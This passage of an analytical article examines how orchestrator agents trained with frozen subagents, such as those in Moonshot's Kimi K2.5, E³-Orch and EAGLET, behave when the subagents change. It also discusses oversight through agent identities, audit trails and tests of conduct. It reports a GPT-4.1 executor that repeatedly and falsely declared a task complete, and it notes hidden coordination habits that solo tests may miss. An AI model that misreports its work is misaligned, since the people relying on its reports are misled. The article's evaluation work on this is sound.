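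This shortcut works only if the deployed subagents have the weights the developer tested, which may not be true of Moonshot's product. It also fails for conduct that depends on several subagents at once, such as spreading an exploit through shared files. For such conduct, the developer has to test the whole team. The DeepMind scientists propose giving every agent a lasting cryptographic identity and keeping verifiable records of important actions, so that investigators can reconstruct chains of delegation. They admit this would be difficult and expensive across an open network, where agents can copy or forge identities. A company that runs every agent in its own harness can keep such records far more easily.

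Freezing also preserves subagents' existing habits, including habits of cooperation. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no public statement on whether OpenAI trains its models to coordinate. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has since said the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to pursue objectives together. A model trained this way would keep its cooperative habits when used as a frozen subagent, and a test of the model working alone might not reveal them.

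Researchers who train such teams have so far given these questions little attention. In Zhang's map of representative works, none of the papers on training methods studies safety directly, and the entries that do are tests of attacks on agents. This may be partly because rare harms take so much computation to detect. If a harmful interaction occurs in 1% of team runs, a developer needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 30 subagents per run and 20,000 tokens per subagent, those runs use 180 million tokens, and the developer has to repeat them for each new version of the orchestrator that training produces.

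## What happens when the subagents are replaced after training

An orchestrator learns to delegate to the subagents it trains with, but the deployed system may use different ones. Replacing them should do little harm if the orchestrator has learned generally useful habits, such as stating the financial year in every brief. But it may instead have learned habits that suit the strengths and faults of the original subagents, and these can fail with a new subagent, even a better one.

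Suppose the training subagent gets 20% of its figures wrong but marks nine in ten of the wrong ones as doubtful. The orchestrator learns to order a second search whenever a report marks a figure as doubtful and to accept everything else. If the second search always corrects the figure, 2% of the final table is wrong. The developer then switches to a subagent that gets only 10% of its figures wrong but never marks any as doubtful. The orchestrator accepts them all, so 10% of the table is wrong, five times as much as before, even though the new subagent makes half as many mistakes as the old one.

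### Which weights K2.5's subagents run

PARL's frozen subagents were intermediate checkpoints, while Moonshot released one finished model. Moonshot does not clearly state which weights the subagents use outside training. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5*, describes the subagents in its tests as "K2.5-based", which could mean the released weights or an earlier checkpoint. The model card, as reproduced by DeepInfra, gives step limits for the main agent and the subagents but does not identify the subagents' weights. In the launch post, also titled *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot says that K2.5 creates and directs the swarm without predefined subagents, but identifies only the orchestrator's model.

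The subagents probably run the released weights. Anyone who builds a swarm from the download has only that checkpoint, unless they add another company's model. Moonshot could run an older checkpoint for the subagents on its own service, but this is less likely because Moonshot says a single model powers the current swarm.

If the subagents do run the released weights, the orchestrator's training has reached them after all, through shared parameters. The earlier formula for how often a subagent shows some conduct c then becomes

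P(c) = Σ_b π_θ(b) · q_θ(c | b)

where the trained weights θ now affect both how often the model writes brief b and how it responds to that brief as a subagent. During training, only the first factor depended on θ. PARL therefore never scored how the updated model behaves as a subagent, because older weights did that work in every rollout.

The size of this effect is unknown, but Moonshot's other experiments show that training a Kimi model on one kind of task can change how it handles others. Reinforcement learning on visual tasks raised K2.5's score on MMLU-Pro, a text-only test of knowledge and reasoning, from 84.7% to 86.4%. When Moonshot trained K2 Thinking with Toggle only on mathematics and programming, the model also gave shorter answers to general and scientific questions.

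PARL may similarly have changed how K2.5 acts when it receives a brief. Practice in writing briefs may have made it better at understanding them. It may also have become used to leaving the detailed work to others, so it might report too early as a subagent. Moonshot also trained K2.5 to search and write code by itself, which is closer to a subagent's work, so the released model is probably a more skilled subagent than the intermediate checkpoints were. Tests of those checkpoints would still provide little evidence about the released model's refusals or the accuracy of its reports.

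If Moonshot used the released weights for the subagents in its evaluations, its swarm scores already include the effect of the replacement. The 78.4% on BrowseComp would then show that the orchestrator works well with its new subagents. Moonshot would need a second run with the subagents used in training to tell whether the replacement helped or hurt.

### Executors that appear only at evaluation

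Liu and colleagues tested replacement directly with E³-Orch. Its orchestrator reads a profile of each executor, listing an anonymous name such as "model_a", the available tools, and rankings by intelligence and cost. The orchestrator is prompted to choose the cheapest model capable of each step. In the published configuration, both training executors are Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the "stronger" one just has a context window of 4,096 tokens instead of 2,048.

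After training, Liu and colleagues tried three other sets of executors:

- GPT-5-mini in place of the Qwen model
- a third executor, the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, alongside two 7-billion-parameter ones
- Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics specialist, in place of the stronger executor, with separate rankings for general and mathematical ability

The table shows their average scores over the seven benchmarks. Reflexion is a single agent that writes notes on its failed attempts before trying again. MasRouter uses a chain of trained controllers to choose how the agents collaborate, which roles they take and which model fills each role.

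| System | Training executors | GPT-5-mini | Third executor added | Mathematics specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, single agent | 28.6 | 60.2 | not reported | not reported |
| MasRouter | 40.0 | 59.9 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Puppeteer | 39.4 | 65.7 | not reported | not reported |
| AgentFlow | 42.1 | 67.3 | 42.9 | 41.6 |
| E³-Orch | 45.4 | 70.2 | 47.7 | 46.3 |

Every system scored higher with GPT-5-mini, which is a much better model, so the lead over a single agent is more informative than the score. E³-Orch led Reflexion, the single agent, by 16.8 points with its training executors and by 10.0 with GPT-5-mini. AgentFlow and Puppeteer, which also train only a coordinating model, each kept about half of their lead. Some narrowing is inevitable because GPT-5-mini alone already scores close to 90% or higher on two of the benchmarks. But MasRouter went from 11.3 points ahead to slightly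 behind, which suggests that what it had learned was of little use with the new model.

MasRouter also lost 7.8 points when the third executor was added, although E³-Orch and AgentFlow improved. In the published configuration, the context windows of the two smaller executors also shrank, to 512 and 2,048 tokens, so MasRouter's score may have dropped because the executors were weaker as well as because it had more of them to choose from.

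The test with the mathematics specialist provides some evidence that E³-Orch's orchestrator uses the profiles. During training, model_b was always the stronger executor, and by the end it received 68% of the calls on ALFWorld's household tasks. In this test, model_b was the mathematics specialist and ranked lower in general ability. An orchestrator that had only memorised "model_b is better" would have sent it most of the household work and probably done worse. Instead, the ALFWorld score rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.0%.

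It is less clear that the orchestrator made good use of the specialist. Its scores rose by an average of 0.8 points on the three mathematics benchmarks and 0.9 on the other four. If it had assigned mathematics to the specialist and everything else to the general model, we would expect the gain to be concentrated in mathematics. Liu and colleagues don't report how often it called each executor in this test. Those counts, or a test with the names and rankings shuffled, would show more directly whether the orchestrator follows the profiles.

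Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tried few configurations, mostly in English, and assumed that the profiles were accurate and stable. A developer may not know how good a new subagent is, and a ranking by intelligence and cost doesn't measure whether it expresses uncertainty or makes up sources. None of the tests replaced the whole pool with weaker models. The tests also didn't include an untrained orchestrator with the same prompt, so it is unclear how much of the transfer came from training and how much from the instruction to match models to steps.

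### A planner for unfamiliar executors

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, tested a simpler kind of delegation on a wider range of models. Their system, EAGLET, has a planner that writes one plan at the start of a task for one executor to follow. The planner, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first learns to imitate plans written by a larger model and is then trained with GRPO. The executors stay frozen during reinforcement learning.

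The reward depends on how much a plan helps two executors of different skill. One is the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the other is a version that had already trained on the same kinds of task. Each attempts the task with and without the plan, and the planner's reward, apart from a point for correct format, is

R = Σ_e I_e · 1.2^(n_e − m_e)

where I_e is 1 if the plan raised executor e's score and 0 otherwise, and n_e and m_e are the numbers of steps it took without and with the plan. If an executor fails after 30 steps on its own but succeeds in 20 with the plan, the plan earns 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 from that executor. A plan that helps only one of the two can still earn a reward, but a plan that helps both earns more.

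Si and colleagues then gave the trained planner's plans to other executors. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar rooms. The last column is the share of each executor's failures that the plans eliminated.

| Executor | Used in training | Without a plan | With a plan | Failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 25.7% | 54.8% | 39% |
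| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the tasks | Yes | 86.9% | 90.2% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 73.4% | 83.9% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 76.3% | 88.1% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 75.5% | 84.0% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | No | 85.8% | 90.5% | 33% |

The plans eliminated about the same share of failures for executors the planner had not trained with as for those it had. This is good evidence that a planner trained with frozen executors can learn something general.

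The choice of training executors still mattered. With GPT-4.1 as the executor, the planner trained on rewards from both Llama models reached 84.0%. Training on rewards from only the weaker model gave 82.7%, and training on rewards from only the stronger one gave 80.0%, hardly better than the 79.6% the planner achieved after imitation alone. The stronger executor already solves about 87% of these tasks, so a plan can seldom improve its result, and the planner rarely earns a reward. Differences of a point or two could be chance, since ALFWorld has only 274 test tasks, but the 4-point gap between training with both models and training with only the stronger one is more convincing.

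Using more varied executors didn't automatically help. The score was 82.5% when Si and colleagues replaced the stronger Llama with a trained Qwen model, and 83.4% when they used three Llama models. They suggest that models from different families respond differently to the same plan for reasons unrelated to its quality, which makes the reward less reliable.

These results apply only partly to a swarm. EAGLET's planner trains for a particular kind of task and never reads reports, so the experiments can't show whether an orchestrator's habits of trusting, checking and combining reports would transfer. Those habits failed in the earlier example with the subagent that never expresses doubt.

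### PARL's own change of subagents

PARL also replaces the subagents during training, when it moves from small models to larger ones. The orchestrator continues to learn after this change, so it can drop behaviors that no longer help, which it cannot do when a developer changes the subagents in a finished product.

Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* reports no measurement of the effect of switching to larger subagents. Its training curves rise smoothly but don't mark when the switch happened. The smooth rise doesn't show whether the orchestrator's habits still suited the larger subagents, because better subagents would raise accuracy even if some of those habits had become unhelpful.

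Moonshot could have checked whether the orchestrator's delegation transferred to the large subagents or had to adapt by testing the same orchestrator with small and large subagents just before the change, and again with the large ones after further training. For example, if accuracy rose from 50% to 65% as soon as the large subagents replaced the small ones, and then stayed there, the delegation would have transferred well. If accuracy rose only to 55% at first and took many more training steps to reach 65%, the orchestrator would probably have had to adapt.

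The order of the changes probably helps with deployment, because the orchestrator finishes training with the larger subagents, which are likely to resemble the released model more closely than the small ones. Si and colleagues' results suggest that the orchestrator could instead train with weaker and stronger subagents from the same model family at the same time. It would then have less opportunity to adapt to one level of skill and forget the other.

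### A test of accuracy and conduct

A useful test would keep the orchestrator's weights fixed and change only the subagents. If accuracy dropped, the orchestrator's learned behavior would not necessarily be the cause, since weaker subagents make almost any team less accurate.

In the earlier example of three subtasks with a 70% success rate, giving each subtask to two subagents raised the team's success from 34% to 75%, under generous assumptions. Suppose the orchestrator had instead trained with a subagent that succeeds 95% of the time. It would have learned to use one subagent per subtask, because each call carries a penalty and a second subagent would add little, and the team would solve 86% of its tasks. If the 70% subagent then replaced the 95% one, the team would solve 34%. About four-fifths of that loss would come from still using only one subagent per subtask, although using two would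 double the number of calls. To measure that share, the developer has to train a second orchestrator with the new subagent and compare the two.

The tests of E³-Orch and EAGLET mainly report accuracy, steps and tokens, which can hide important differences in how agents behave. In one EAGLET example, GPT-4.1 had to put a hot cup in a cabinet. Without a plan, it used a mug instead and then repeatedly declared the task complete until it ran out of steps. With EAGLET's plan, it found a cup and finished in 16 steps. The score records the first attempt as a failure but omits the false claims of success, which would matter a good deal if an orchestrator had to rely on the agent's report.

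The replacements should therefore include subagents that are about as accurate as the original but behave differently.

| Replacement subagent | What the orchestrator should do | Conduct to record |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Notice more failures and send help | Wrong reports it accepts |
| Stronger | Stop ordering unnecessary checks | Redundant subagents |
| Equally accurate, never expresses doubt | Look for other signs of error | Unsupported claims in the final answer |
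| Equally accurate, refuses more often | Explain legitimate requests and drop harmful ones | Briefs that hide a harmful purpose |
| Equally accurate, careless with files | Set clear limits in the brief | Changes that nobody requested |

For K2.5, the most informative comparison would keep the released model as orchestrator and test the intermediate checkpoints against the released weights as subagents. Moonshot could also send the same saved briefs to both sets of subagents, to see how their behavior had changed before the orchestrator reacted to it. Outsiders can't run either comparison because Moonshot released only the finished model. They can pair K2.5 with other companies' models, as *SwarmBench* did, but to measure what it loses with unfamiliar subagents, they would also need to run it with subagents from its own family in the same harness.
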